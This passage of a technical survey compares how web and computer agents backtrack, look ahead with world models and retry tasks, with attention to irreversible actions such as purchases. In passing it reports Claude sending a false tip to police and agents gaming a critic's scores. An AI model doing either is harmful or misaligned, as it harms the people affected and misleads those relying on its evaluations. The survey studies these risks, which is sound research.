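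The first check often raises false alarms. On WebArena, the second check confirmed only about 37% of the actions the first had flagged. That figure may still be too high, because the second check counts a POST request as a change even if it only runs a search. Missed changes matter more for safety than false alarms, but Dihan and colleagues do not report how many real changes both checks missed.

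Links that change data are an old problem. Willison (2005) described in *Fighting RFCs with RFCs* how Google's Web Accelerator, which loaded links in advance to speed up browsing, was in effect clicking every "delete this" link in some password-protected applications and bypassing the prompts that asked users to confirm. By convention, a GET request should only retrieve data, but nothing forces a site to follow this. "Log out" is often a plain link too, so WebOperator's first check would treat it as safe, although Dihan and colleagues list logging out as a destructive action.

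The rule for visitors who are not logged in is riskier, because many shops accept guest orders and many public forms require no account. Claude was barred from logging in when it sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police, so WebOperator's first check would have let that submission through. The second check might have detected it, but only after the tip was sent.

Missed changes also make the second tab less reliable, because it shares its login and cart with the first. If a shop adds a lamp to the cart through an ordinary link, both checks miss the change. The agent may later replay the click in the second tab and add another lamp, which stays in the cart after the tab is closed. The second tab protects the page in the first tab but cannot protect stored state from repeated actions, although Dihan and colleagues describe it as a reliable backup for when the checks fail.

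### How much does safe backtracking add?

WebOperator completed 54.6% of WebArena's 812 tasks with GPT-4o. According to Dihan and colleagues' instructions for their code, the 20-step limit excludes the steps the agent takes to backtrack. The agent also receives examples from earlier runs on WebArena's own sites, so it starts with some information about them.

The test on 155 tasks, in which the team added one part at a time, shows where the gains came from.

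| Part added | Tasks completed | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, one proposed action per step | 74 | – |
| Only offer actions that the page allows | 76 | +2 |
| Reject invalid actions before executing them | 83 | +7 |
| Propose several actions | 82 | −1 |
| Merge equivalent actions | 84 | +2 |
| Vary the prompt, including examples from earlier runs | 85 | +1 |
| Plain tree search | 80 | −5 |
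| Handle destructive actions and use checkpoints | 80 | 0 |
| Choose actions by type, postponing risky ones and endings | 91 | +11 |
| Replay in a second tab with page comparison | 93 | +2 |

Better action generation alone let the agent solve 11 more tasks, without any search. Adding the complete search raised the total by another eight, but would have lowered it without the rule for choosing actions. Adding checkpoints, new tree roots and the second tab to plain search raised the total by only two tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

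The selection rule added 11 tasks. It postpones destructive actions, which is part of searching safely, but it also keeps the agent from ending the task too early. Three of the 11 tasks were on the map site, which is read-only, so postponing destructive actions probably did not help there. The test cannot separate the two effects on the other sites.

Dihan and colleagues conclude that reliable backtracking is essential. Their success rates offer little support for this, but success rates are a poor measure of safety, because a grader may pass a run that left unwanted changes behind. Counting those changes would better test whether the safeguards work.

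The team also ran WebOperator on part of WebVoyager, a benchmark that uses live websites. It completed 82 of 129 tasks (63.6%), compared with 63 (48.8%) for AgentOccam, an agent that does not search. This shows that the method can run on sites that nobody can reset. However, 14 of the 19 additional successes were on arXiv, Hugging Face and Wolfram Alpha, where people mostly look things up. Only one task used Amazon and two used Booking.com, and both agents completed all three. The team did not test WebOperator without search on these sites, so its lead may come mostly from better action generation. A person could also step in when a site showed a CAPTCHA.

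### Letting the model decide when to go back

WebOperator goes back whenever the next action in its queue belongs to another page. In *Enhancing Web Agents with Explicit Rollback Mechanisms*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025) instead let the language model decide when to go back. They later published the method as *WebRollback*.

After each action, the model compares the old and new pages, notes any useful information and chooses whether to continue. Its prompt includes warnings that going back has significant drawbacks and that a page with no immediate benefit may still lead to something useful. If the model decides to go back, it receives a second prompt listing the earlier steps. It picks one to return to and writes down what it learned, so that it does not repeat the mistake. The browser then opens the address it recorded for that step. This can take the model back several pages at once,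 while the browser's back button goes back only one.

The team compared this with two other strategies on live sites. One agent followed a single path, though it could still use the back button or return to the starting page. The other used best-first search and went to whichever page had the highest score. The agents had up to 16 steps, and GPT-4o graded the runs.

| Model | Tasks | Straight ahead | Best-first search | Model decides |
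|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Mind2Web-Live | 20.9% | 21.2% | 24.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | WebVoyager | 38.1% | 39.8% | 44.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Mind2Web-Live | 24.5% | 23.8% | 27.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | WebVoyager | 49.6% | 48.0% | 51.9% |
| GPT-4o | Random subset of 100 | 38.5% | 32.8% | 43.5% |

None of these agents could reset a site, so the gains cannot come from undoing changes to stored state. With GPT-4o, best-first search did worse than working without backtracking. It also changed pages 7.0 times per task, compared with 3.5 for the agent whose model decided when to go back. *WebRollback* attributes this to the scores, because a page on the way to the goal may show no sign of the goal yet, and best-first search then leaves it for one that looks better.

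The straight-ahead agent got stuck and had to recover in 19% of tasks, compared with 7% for the agent with explicit rollback. The two performed about equally with a limit of eight steps, and the difference grew with larger limits. The extra judgement after each action requires more model calls, so agents with equal step limits did not necessarily use equal computation.

The model has to be good enough to judge its own progress. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, completed about 3% of WebVoyager tasks with each of the three strategies. After training on examples from a larger model, it completed 33.9% without backtracking and 37.4% with rollback.

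We can learn little about irreversible actions from these results. Zhang, Fang and colleagues had to exclude sites that blocked their agent or did not load reliably, which left 42 tasks from Mind2Web-Live and 342 from WebVoyager. The excluded sites include Amazon, Booking.com, two large airlines and the ticket seller StubHub. The method has no check for destructive actions, and *WebRollback* acknowledges that payments and emails "require specialized handling".

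### Faster returns in Branch-and-Browse

In Branch-and-Browse, He and colleagues also backtrack by loading a saved address and then repeating the remaining actions, including any typing. Dihan and colleagues describe the method as replaying the whole path from the start, but it starts from the nearest saved address, much as WebOperator does. It does not replay in a second tab, compare the page with a saved copy or treat destructive actions differently.

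Their method, which aims to make search faster, cut the average time for a successful WebArena task from 20.8 minutes with Koh and colleagues' search to 12.4 minutes. Most of the saving came from evaluating waiting pages in the background while the main search continued. Replaying from the nearest address contributed only a little.

This background work can also open links before the search has chosen them. He et al. limit it to clicks that lead to a known address and leave typing and selecting for later. This is harmless on most sites, but like Google's Web Accelerator, it assumes that opening a link changes nothing. If a page has a "Delete" link, the agent could delete the item before the search has chosen that link.

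Branch-and-Browse's success rate on WebArena rose from 35.8% to 39.8% when SteP, the agent with human-written instructions, chose the actions within the search. Tree search and better action selection can therefore complement each other. All of these tests used self-hosted sites, so they do not show how often a saved address would fail on the live web.

### What the three methods assume about a site

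Avoiding resets makes the agent depend more on how the site behaves.

| Assumption | Methods that rely on it | Example where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| An address brings back the same page | All three, though WebOperator tests this by reloading | An application that shows every screen at one address |
| Opening an address changes nothing | All three | A link that deletes an item |
| The agent can do without unsaved text | WebRollback | A half-completed delivery form |
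| Repeating the last few actions has no lasting effect | WebOperator and Branch-and-Browse | A click that adds a second lamp to the cart |
| Request methods show whether data has changed | WebOperator | A search that uses POST |
| Nobody else changes the relevant data | All three, though WebOperator may notice a change | Another customer buys the last lamp B |

WebOperator's reload test can cause harm if requesting the page's address triggers a change, because reloading repeats the request. Its other checks mostly fail safely. When a page no longer matches its saved copy, the agent loses a branch of its search but can continue the task. WebRollback and Branch-and-Browse have no equivalent check and may continue from a page that only resembles the earlier one.

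## Can an agent look ahead without acting?

An agent can look ahead by consulting a world model, which predicts what an action would do without carrying it out. For example, it can predict the result of clicking "Place order" before deciding whether to click. The site doesn't change until the agent has made its choice, so the agent never has to undo an action it only imagined. Gu and colleagues built an agent called WebDreamer on this idea and compared it with tree search.

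### How WebDreamer chooses an action

In the main version of WebDreamer, GPT-4o does every job, with a different prompt for each. One round goes as follows:

1. The model proposes several actions for the current page and drops those that look irrelevant to the task.
2. For each remaining action, it looks at the screenshot and describes in words what would change on the page.
3. It scores the predicted result as 1, 0.5 or 0, on the same scale as Koh and colleagues' value function, and the agent averages several such verdicts.
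4. The agent executes the action with the highest average, observes the real page and starts again.

The rule for choosing an action is

aₜ = argmax score(sim(oₜ, a)), over all a in A′ₜ

Here, oₜ is the current page, A′ₜ is the set of actions left after the filter, sim is the world model's prediction, and argmax picks the action with the highest score. The model can also look further ahead by generating a next action on the predicted page and predicting its result, up to a depth of H actions. Gu and colleagues set H to 1 in their main experiments.

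Suppose the agent is at the lamp shop's checkout with lamp A in the cart and is considering three actions. The predictions and verdicts are invented.

| Action | Predicted change | Verdicts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click "Place order" | A page confirms the order and shows a delivery date | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| Open "Delivery times" | A help page lists delivery times for each lamp | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 |
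| Click "Continue shopping" | The list of lamps appears again | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.375 |

The agent opens the help page. If the page has nothing about lamps, the agent has lost one click and chooses again.

Only the shop's server holds lamp A's delivery date, so the world model has to predict it. If the model wrongly predicted a confirmation page reading "Arrives Thursday", the verdicts might be 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. "Place order" would then score 0.75, and the agent would buy the wrong lamp on the real site. The scoring prompt includes a warning that predictions may not match the real site, but WebDreamer's algorithm treats irreversible actions like any others.

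### WebDreamer against tree search

Gu and colleagues ran three GPT-4o agents on 233 VisualWebArena tasks. The task counts below follow from the published percentages.

| | No planning | WebDreamer | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 17.6% | 23.6% | 26.2% |
| Tasks completed | 41 | 55 | 61 |
| Actions per shopping task | 4.5 | 4.5 | 11.4 |
| Time per shopping task | 88 seconds | 179 seconds | 786 seconds |

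WebDreamer thus achieved 6.0 of the 8.6 points that tree search gained. (Another table in the same paper lists WebDreamer at 23.2%, which would be 54 tasks.)

The remaining gap of 2.6 points, or six tasks, is too small to distinguish from noise. If the two results came from separate samples of 233 tasks, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.236 × 0.764 / 233 + 0.262 × 0.738 / 233) ≈ 0.040

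or 4.0 points. The 95% confidence interval for tree search's lead then runs from about −5 to +10 points. In fact both agents attempted the same tasks, which allows a more sensitive test if one knows which tasks each agent completed. The totals do not show this. With a lead of six tasks, an exact paired test would reach the usual 5% threshold only if tree search had completed every task that WebDreamer did, plus six more. If WebDreamer had completed even one task that tree search failed, a gap this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

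WebDreamer's lead over the agent without planning has an interval of about −1 to +13 points, so by the same reasoning, these 233 tasks alone don't establish that the world model helps.

The difference in time is much clearer. WebDreamer was just over four times as fast as tree search on all three sites, since it had no paths to replay and carried out less than half as many actions. It still took two to three times as long as the agent without planning, because the model has to generate extra text for each prediction and evaluation.

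Gu and colleagues also tested WebDreamer on live sites, where Koh and colleagues' search could not run. WebDreamer raised the success rate from 26.0% to 37.0% on 100 tasks from Online-Mind2Web, and from 20.2% to 25.0% on the 104 tasks of Mind2Web-Live. An automatic grader scored the Online-Mind2Web runs. It agrees with people about 85% of the time, so some of those results may be wrong.

Together with VisualWebArena, this makes 437 tasks, of which the agent completed 88 without planning and 118 with it. The gain is 6.9 percentage points, with an interval of about 1 to 12. This is reasonable evidence that WebDreamer's planning helps, and the agent never returned a site to an earlier state. The live comparison does not include a search agent, so it cannot show whether search would have done better on those sites. A search that reopens saved addresses, like the one tested in *WebRollback*, could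 have run on them.

### A world model trained on WebArena's sites

The agent in *Web Agents with World Models* follows much the same steps, but a smaller model makes the predictions. The researchers recorded about 14,000 actions on WebArena's own sites and trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, to predict their results. The model learned to describe only what changes, such as an updated price, because most of a page stays the same after a click. The agent completed 22.0% of 200 test tasks with this model, compared with 14.5% with a version that had to predict the full page.

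On the full benchmark, the world model raised a GPT-4o agent's success rate from 12.8% to 16.6%. This gain of 3.8 points is close to the 4.2 points that tree search added to Koh and colleagues' agent. The paper emphasises relative gains, which are slightly higher for the world model (29.7% against 28.0%) only because its agent started from a lower score.

The world-model agent took 140 seconds per task, and tree search took 748. Tree search also cost 6.8 times as much in fees to the model's provider. The paper attributes this to the screenshots that the tree-search agent reads, so replacing real actions with predictions doesn't fully explain the saving in fees. The fees exclude the cost of running the world model and the value function, which the researchers hosted themselves.

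This agent had an advantage over WebDreamer's GPT-4o version because its world model was trained on the benchmark's own sites. To get the same benefit on a real shopping site, someone would first have to record thousands of actions there.

### Do the predictions themselves help?

An agent that compares several actions may do better even if it predicts nothing. *GTA1* (Savarese, Xiong and Li, 2025) presents such an agent for computer use. At each step, OpenAI's o3 model proposes eight actions, then judges them and picks one. A second model finds where on the screen to click. Savarese and colleagues chose this design because actions in graphical interfaces are often irreversible.

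Choosing among eight proposals raised the success rate on OSWorld's desktop tasks from 41.3% to 43.4% with a limit of 50 steps, and from 43.4% to 45.2% with a limit of 100. OSWorld has 369 tasks, so each gain is only seven or eight tasks. The proposals add little delay because the model can generate them in parallel.

Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *GAIA*, trained a specialised judge, or critic, on correct and incorrect actions that real agents had proposed. It raised one agent's accuracy in choosing steps on recorded Android tasks from 55.8% to 64.5%. But the critic offers limited protection against irreversible actions, because the selection rule executes the first of the eight proposals even if the critic judges them all to be wrong.

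To measure what predictions add, an experiment has to compare the same agent with and without them while it ranks several actions in both cases. Three experiments do this:

- On VisualWebArena's shopping tasks, Gu and colleagues removed the predictions and had the model score the proposed actions directly. This was slightly better than no planning but well behind WebDreamer.
- In *Web Agents with World Models*, predictions raised the success rate on the 200 test tasks from 18.0% to 22.0%.
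- *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) reports results on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks. A GPT-4o agent completed 13.9% with one proposal per step, 21.8% when it ranked five, and 28.5% when it also saw a predicted result for each.

The gains from prediction in the last two experiments are eight and 11 tasks. Either could be due to chance, but all three experiments found a gain. The WebArena-Lite result shows that ranking alone can account for more than half of the total improvement, so comparing against an agent that proposes only one action exaggerates the value of the world model.

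In *WebWorld*, Xiao, Tu and colleagues (2026) found smaller benefits on MiniWoB++, a benchmark of short tasks on simple pages. Their world model raised an agent's score from 64.3% to 65.5% when GPT-4o compared the predictions, and to 67.5% when GPT-5 did. They conclude that world models are more useful for generating training data than for looking ahead.

Even an agent that could perfectly predict the result of each action would sometimes choose the wrong one. In a test in *Web Agents with World Models*, GPT-4o had to pick the correct action from ten. It chose correctly 53% of the time when it saw only the current page, and 73% of the time when it also saw the real page that each action led to.

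Agents may also use predictions badly. According to *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026), agents with access to a world model tend to hesitate, over-analyse and misinterpret the simulated results.

### How accurate are web world models?

*Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* offers the most direct test. A world model is given a page and an action and describes the result. A language model judge then gets this description and two real pages, one reached by that action and the other by a different action from the same starting point. The judge has to pick the page that fits the description, so guessing would be right half the time.

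| World model | Correct matches |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, without special training | 49.4% |
| WebWorld-8B, from Xiao and colleagues | 70.2% |
| Dreamer-7B, from Gu and colleagues | 74.5% |
| New model, trained to reproduce the next page | 47.8% |
| New model, trained to make the pages distinguishable | 80.8% |

The last two rows use the same base model and the same data, so the difference comes from the training goal. A model that copies out a whole page may get nearly all of it right and still miss the one line the click changed. The best model was wrong about one time in five. Its training and test data both came from WebArena's sites, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar shop.

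GPT-4o's score is surprising because WebDreamer worked at least as well with GPT-4o as with Dreamer-7B. Its success rates with GPT-4o and Dreamer-7B were 23.6% and 21.9% on VisualWebArena, 37.0% and 35.0% on Online-Mind2Web, and 25.0% and 24.0% on Mind2Web-Live. The matching test used text versions of pages, whereas WebDreamer's world models received screenshots, which may explain part of the contradiction. A world model's accuracy on such a test does not reliably predict how much it will help an agent.

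Xiao and colleagues instead measured accuracy by having a judge score how well each predicted page reflected the real effect of the action. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 71.3 out of 100, their largest WebWorld model 71.0 and GPT-4o 59.5. They also report that WebWorld tends to predict overly optimistic results that suit the agent's action. This error is dangerous for a web agent because it makes a bad action look like progress, as in the example of the lamp that "arrives Thursday".

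### Why predictions fail

Some effects of an action never appear on the page. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to manage equipment, staff requests and other internal work. The paper's version has more than 4,000 automatic rules. In one example, assigning an employee another piece of equipment lowers that employee's security clearance, and a second rule then takes away any equipment that requires the higher clearance. The agent sees only a message that the assignment succeeded.

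Language models scored below 30% when Gupta and colleagues asked them to predict how actions would change a database. The agents used software commands instead of a browser, but a website can also have hidden rules. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached the goal in 32% of 50 tasks, but in only 4% did it reach the goal without breaking a rule. When it could read a log of every database change, these figures rose to 58% and 30%. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may predict better, but no model can reliably infer a company's private rules from a page that does not mention them.

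Unfamiliar sites cause other errors. *Web Agents with World Models* examined 50 faulty predictions. In 42% of them, the model had invented something, such as products that the shop did not sell. In 26%, it had misunderstood how part of the site worked. For example, it expected a search to succeed even though the agent had added the new search term to the old one instead of replacing it. Another 24% were true but too vague to be useful.

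More training data has so far brought small gains. Gu and colleagues gave Dreamer-7B 25,000 extra examples from each VisualWebArena site, which raised the number of tasks it completed from 51 to 54 out of 233. An agent that looks ahead without acting also depends on data that other software collected by acting on websites. Gu and colleagues' software clicked and typed at random on live pages to record 3.1 million interactions, and Xiao and colleagues' crawlers also filled in forms. Both teams filtered out harmful material, but deleting a recording does not undo what the click did to the site, and some of those effects may be irreversible.

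Errors also compound with depth, as they do in a long replay, because each prediction starts from the one before it. At 80% accuracy per step, a world model gets three steps in a row right only about 51% of the time. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text-based world models, warns that accuracy on single steps does not guarantee reliability over many.

*GUI-CC* (Fu, Yang et al., 2026) measured the effect on phone apps. Each model predicted the screen that would follow each action, starting from a real screen and then from its own previous prediction. Claude Opus 4.7, the best model overall, scored 99.6 out of 100 for producing usable screens but 16.4 for progress on the task. Typical failures were losing a setting the user had saved or drifting into a different app. Giving the model the full history of screens and actions made its predictions more consistent, but the model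 still made little progress on the task.

WebDreamer had a similar problem when Gu and colleagues increased H to 2 and 3. It still beat the agent without planning, but by less than with H = 1. The model began to generate convenient actions that were not available on the predicted page, so every path seemed to lead towards the goal and the scores no longer separated good actions from bad ones. With H = 1, the agent sees the real page after every action, so a wrong prediction cannot distort the next one. Agents for software engineering can use the same kind of one-step lookahead.

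*Web Agents with World Models* tested a compromise in which the agent used predictions to compare actions at each step and took real actions to search deeper. With three options per step, searching three steps deep raised the success rate from 17.1% to 19.6%. Comparing nine options at a single step did slightly better, at 20.5%, without the agent having to try out any actions on the site.

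## Do repeated attempts raise the same problem?

An agent that cannot return to the middle of a task may still be able to start the whole task again. Best-of-N selection restarts the task to make N complete attempts, and a judge picks one, as in Koh and colleagues' re-ranking of complete runs. Reflexion has the model write notes on each failed attempt before it tries again. Researchers also use repeated attempts for scoring. The pass@N metric counts a task as solved if any of N attempts succeeds.

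Repeated attempts don't require snapshots or replay, and for tasks that only read a site, anyone can make them on the live web. But if an attempt places an order, starting again with a clean account requires a reset, as it does in tree search.

### What pass@N measures

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

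1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Suppose an agent orders the right lamp in 30% of its attempts. The probability that five attempts all fail is 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17, so its pass@5 is 83%, even though the agent hasn't become any better at choosing lamps.

Attempts are not independent if changes left over from one affect the next.

Even with independent attempts, putting a benchmark's average success rate into the formula gives too high a result, because some tasks are harder than others. An agent that solves half of the tasks 60% of the time and never solves the other half also averages 30%. Its pass@5 is 0.5 × (1 − 0.4⁵) ≈ 49%, since further attempts don't help with tasks it can never solve.

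Andreux, Bakler and colleagues (2025), in *Surfer 2*, report that their agent completed 60.1% of OSWorld's desktop tasks in one attempt, 72.0% when allowed five attempts (pass@5) and 77.0% when allowed ten (pass@10). They compare this with a human score of 72.4% and conclude that the agent exceeds human performance when it has multiple attempts. But the benchmark's grader identifies the successful attempt, and a user without a grader wouldn't know which of the ten results to keep. On WebArena, where the agent's score rose from 69.6% to 84.9% at pass@10, they acknowledge that extra attempts mainly show what the agent can do and don't make a single run more reliable.

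To turn pass@N into a result for the user, something has to choose an attempt:

success rate of best-of-N = pass@N × q

Here, q is the chance that the judge picks a successful attempt when there is one. The grader has q = 1. In the example with a pass@5 of 83%, a judge with q = 0.7 would lower the success rate to 58%, and picking at random would lower it back to 30%.

For questions with short answers, the judge can be a majority vote. *TRACE* (2026) instead trains a model to choose among 16 runs of agents that answer questions by searching. On questions that need long searches, the model chose a correct answer 78.6% of the time, 3.1 points more than majority voting. These agents only look things up, so the 15 rejected runs do no harm.

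### Restarting software tasks

The most informative experiment on restarts comes from software engineering. In *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents*, Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues tested agents on 50 randomly chosen problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues in open-source programs. The agent edits the code in a Docker container and submits its changes as a patch, which the benchmark then tests.

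In a non-serializable environment, a program cannot save and reload states at an arbitrary step, and each action changes the state in place, perhaps irreversibly. The agent therefore cannot go back a step or try two actions from the same state.

Saving Docker containers with CRIU does not make them serializable in this sense. Zainullina and colleagues point out that it may not preserve memory shared between programs or the channels they use to communicate. Background programs can also be restored with different process IDs and lose their links to the programs that started them.

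Replaying the agent's commands in a new container is slow if they compile code or run tests. It can also lead to a different state, as it can on live sites. In a container, this is partly because the computer may run its programs in a different order. Another team's method restores only the files the agent has changed. This helps in practice, but Zainullina and colleagues expect it to fail when timing or an outside system matters.

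Better tools can make more environments serializable. BunshinRL does this by copying running containers. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) tries out each proposed action in a separate virtual machine restored to the agent's current state. Timing can still differ between machines. For example, installing Spotify can take four seconds on the main machine and more than five on a copy.

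Zainullina and colleagues used two methods that work without saved states. Both rely on a critic, a model trained on 80,000 earlier attempts to predict whether an action will lead to success. In one-step lookahead, the agent proposes four actions, the critic scores them and the agent carries out the best one. This works with forward-only access because the agent never executes the other three. In trajectory selection, the agent makes several complete attempts, and the critic picks one by scoring the last action of each.

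| Method | Qwen agent, no reruns | Qwen agent, with reruns | GPT-4o agent, with reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 16.2% | 22.8% | 22.0% |
| One-step lookahead | 26.8% | 32.4% | 29.2% |
| Selection among 5 attempts | 27.2% | 32.3% | 34.0% |
| Selection among 10 attempts | 31.3% | 37.6% | – |
| Lookahead and 5 attempts | 36.5% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Lookahead and 10 attempts | 41.7% | 44.1% | – |

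The paper's default results, in the columns with reruns, already include restarts. If a run ended before the agent submitted a patch, for example because the model reached its context limit, the agent started again, up to ten more times. The Qwen agent averaged about 1.65 extra runs per problem, so five attempts could mean about 13 runs.

Rerunning alone raised the basic Qwen agent's success rate from 16.2% to 22.8%. The software only checked whether the agent had submitted a patch, so no judge was needed to assess the patches. The model stayed the same, so the gain is fairly direct evidence that restart access can help, although the reruns also used more computation. The basic GPT-4o agent did not improve with reruns.

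For the Qwen agent, lookahead helped about as much as choosing among five attempts, so the two methods would look equal in a table of success rates. But only lookahead would work for a user whose task allows a single try. With GPT-4o, choosing among attempts worked better than lookahead, perhaps because the critic wasn't trained on GPT-4o runs and judged that agent's individual steps less accurately.

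The team averaged the Qwen agent's results over ten repetitions. This reduces random variation between runs but not the uncertainty from using only 50 problems. On the full benchmark, the agent reached 40.8% with eight proposals per step and 15 attempts.

The simple formula also gave estimates that were much too high in this experiment. With reruns, the basic Qwen agent averaged 22.8%, from which the formula predicts a pass@5 of 73% and a pass@15 of 98%. The actual figures were 41.8% and 54.0%. The critic's choice among five attempts succeeded on 32.3% of problems, about halfway between the average attempt and pass@5.

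Judges can also become less reliable when an agent optimises for their scores. With lookahead, the critic's average score for failed attempts rose because the agent chose actions the critic rated highly, including some it overrated.

### Discarded patches and discarded purchases

The software agent can safely discard four patches out of five, because a patch has no effect on the real program until someone adds it, and deleting the containers removes the rejected work. But a purchase takes effect during the attempt, before any judge can compare the results. If an agent used best-of-5 in the lamp shop, the customer would have five orders and no way to cancel four of them.

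Making one attempt at a time and stopping at the first success leads to fewer orders. With a 30% chance of success and at most five attempts, the expected number of wrong orders is

0.7 + 0.7² + 0.7³ + 0.7⁴ + 0.7⁵ ≈ 1.9

The agent would have a pass@5 of 83%, and the customer would receive almost two wrong lamps per task.

Sometimes an agent can prepare several versions of a purchase and complete only one, as it can with software patches or email drafts. For example, it could fill in five flight bookings up to the payment page and pay for only one. This works only if everything that matters is visible before payment.

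Failed attempts at software tasks can do harm too, for example if the agent publishes a package or changes a shared database. They can also affect the next attempt if it starts in the same workspace. *SWE-Residual* (2026) tests coding agents both from a clean start and from the state an earlier agent left behind. One strategy tested in *AgentRewind* (2026) starts every attempt with clean files and an empty message history, and carries over only a record of past failures.

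### Retrying after reflection

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) introduced this kind of restart with notes. An evaluator decides whether each attempt failed. If it did, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong, the environment resets, and the next attempt begins with the latest reflections in the prompt.

In one Reflexion example, an agent must examine a mug under a desk lamp in a simulated house. It picks up the mug but fails to use the lamp. It then writes in its reflection that the lamp is on desk 1, and on the second attempt it goes straight there. The note is useful because the reset has put the lamp back in the same place. With Reflexion, the agent completed 130 of 134 such household tasks over repeated attempts. The agents without reflections also had resets, so the comparison isolates the effect of the notes.

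The evaluator matters as much for repeated attempts as it does in best-of-N. For the household tasks, a simple rule triggered a retry when the agent repeated itself or took more than 30 actions. For the HotPotQA questions, the software compared each answer with the correct one, so the agent learned from the grader when to try again.

It is less clear how much reflections add to plain retries. Shinn and colleagues found that plain retries solved none of the HotPotQA questions the agent had failed at first. Bai, Miao and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with GPT-4o-mini in *VRL-Bench*. Plain retries raised its success rate from 36% to 50% over five attempts, and retries with reflections raised it to 49%.

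They also tested both approaches on 100 purchases in WebShop, a simulated shop, with up to six attempts each.

| Model | Plain retry | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 39% | 55% |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 50% | 46% |

The 16-point gain with GPT-5.4 nano has a 95% interval of 8 to 25 points, so the notes clearly helped that model. GLM-4.7-FlashX had a lower success rate with notes than without. One reason may be that a wrong explanation of a failure keeps the agent pursuing the wrong approach.

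Each task ended at the first success, so these percentages are pass@6 scores. Judging by the average number of attempts, GPT-5.4 nano failed an average of 3.8 times per task with plain retries and 3.2 times with Reflexion. Some failed runs may have reached the step limit without buying anything, but others ended in a wrong purchase. In one example, which used Bai and colleagues' own retry method, the agent bought a make-up foundation in the right shade but failed the task, then succeeded with a different product.

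Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents*, replaced WebArena's grader with a learned judge, GPT-4V, which agreed with the grader on 80.6% of runs. Up to three rounds of Reflexion with this judge raised the agent's success rate from 15.6% to about 20%, a relative gain of 29%. Other papers list this agent as AutoEval in their tables, so they rank an agent that restarts tasks alongside agents that get one run. The success rate of about 20% also supports the lower of the two scores those tables give AutoEval.

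Pan and colleagues found in a preliminary study that the judge did more damage when it mistook a success for a failure than when it missed a failure. After a success was wrongly rejected, the agent repeated the task and nearly always failed. For programming tasks, Shinn and colleagues prefer this kind of mistake, because the agent can realise that the test was wrong and keep its original code. In a real shop, the same mistake could lead the agent to place a second order.

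### Ten attempts on a desktop

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, apply best-of-N to desktop tasks. Their agent, Agent S3, attempts the same task several times, and a method called Behavior Best-of-N picks one attempt:

1. For each action, a model compares the screenshots before and after it and writes down what changed. For clicks and drags, it also gets a mark where the pointer acted and an enlarged view of that area.
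2. These notes, together with the first and last screenshots, form a short account of the attempt.
3. A judge reads the accounts of all attempts side by side and chooses one.

With GPT-5 and a limit of 100 steps, Agent S3 completed 62.6% of OSWorld tasks in one attempt and 69.9% when the judge chose among ten attempts. With the smaller GPT-5 Mini, selection raised the success rate from 49.8% to 60.2%. The written accounts contributed to this gain, since the success rate was 56.0% when the judge saw only screenshots. Comparing attempts side by side worked better than scoring each separately.

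The judge still missed some successful attempts. With four GPT-5 attempts per task, at least one succeeded on 74.7% of tasks, but the judge chose a successful one on 66.5%. With ten attempts per task, 159 tasks had both successes and failures. The judge chose a success on 78.4% of these, according to the benchmark's grader. This rose to 92.8% after people reviewed the disagreements, because the grader sometimes rejects valid solutions.

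Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues state that the method assumes every attempt begins from the same state and no attempt affects another. Virtual machines that can be saved and duplicated meet these conditions. Running them in parallel keeps the wait close to that of a single attempt, although ten attempts still require about ten times as many model calls. On the user's own desktop, attempts could interfere with one another, for example by editing the same spreadsheet. With virtual machines, the user would have to switch to the selected machine or copy its files back, and it would lack any work done in the meantime.

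Using separate machines doesn't help if the attempts share online accounts. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues name Amazon shopping carts, email and Google Drive as examples. They followed the common practice of leaving out the eight OSWorld tasks that require a Google Drive login, so their OSWorld results provide little evidence about this problem.

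## How should methods with different access be compared?

A fair comparison tests methods with the same access and records the actions each agent took, including those on branches it later discarded.

### Setting up the runs

Researchers should state whether each method's access level is forward-only, restart, replay or snapshot, and whether going back restores stored state or only the browser. The label "tree search" doesn't specify either. If an agent uses feedback from the benchmark's grader to decide when to try again, they should state that too.

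Rankings should only compare methods with the same level of access, because the advantages of resets can otherwise be mistaken for better decisions. Dihan and colleagues took a step towards this with their table of tree-search agents, but they grouped methods by type rather than by access, so searches that backtrack in different ways share one ranking.

To connect the levels, researchers can run each search method twice, once as designed and once with resets disabled. The effect of access on that method is then

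Δ = success rate with resets − success rate without resets

In the second run, the harness rejects every request to reset or restore the site until the task ends. The agent may still press the back button or reopen an address, as any customer can. The method's designers should choose a fallback for the reset, such as reopening saved addresses, and adjust it on tasks outside the test. Deleting the reset without a fallback would be unfair, because a search written to resume from the list of lamps might keep clicking on the wrong page.

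All runs need the same model, prompts, page format and limits. Zhang and colleagues did this for the searches they implemented themselves. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found it difficult when they ran nine models on nine benchmarks in a shared harness for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. Some providers changed the model behind a name without notice, so competing methods should run at about the same time. Claude models also did better with one web-agent program, Browser Use, while OpenAI's models did better with another, SeeAct, so a result is more convincing if it holds in two harnesses.

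### What to record

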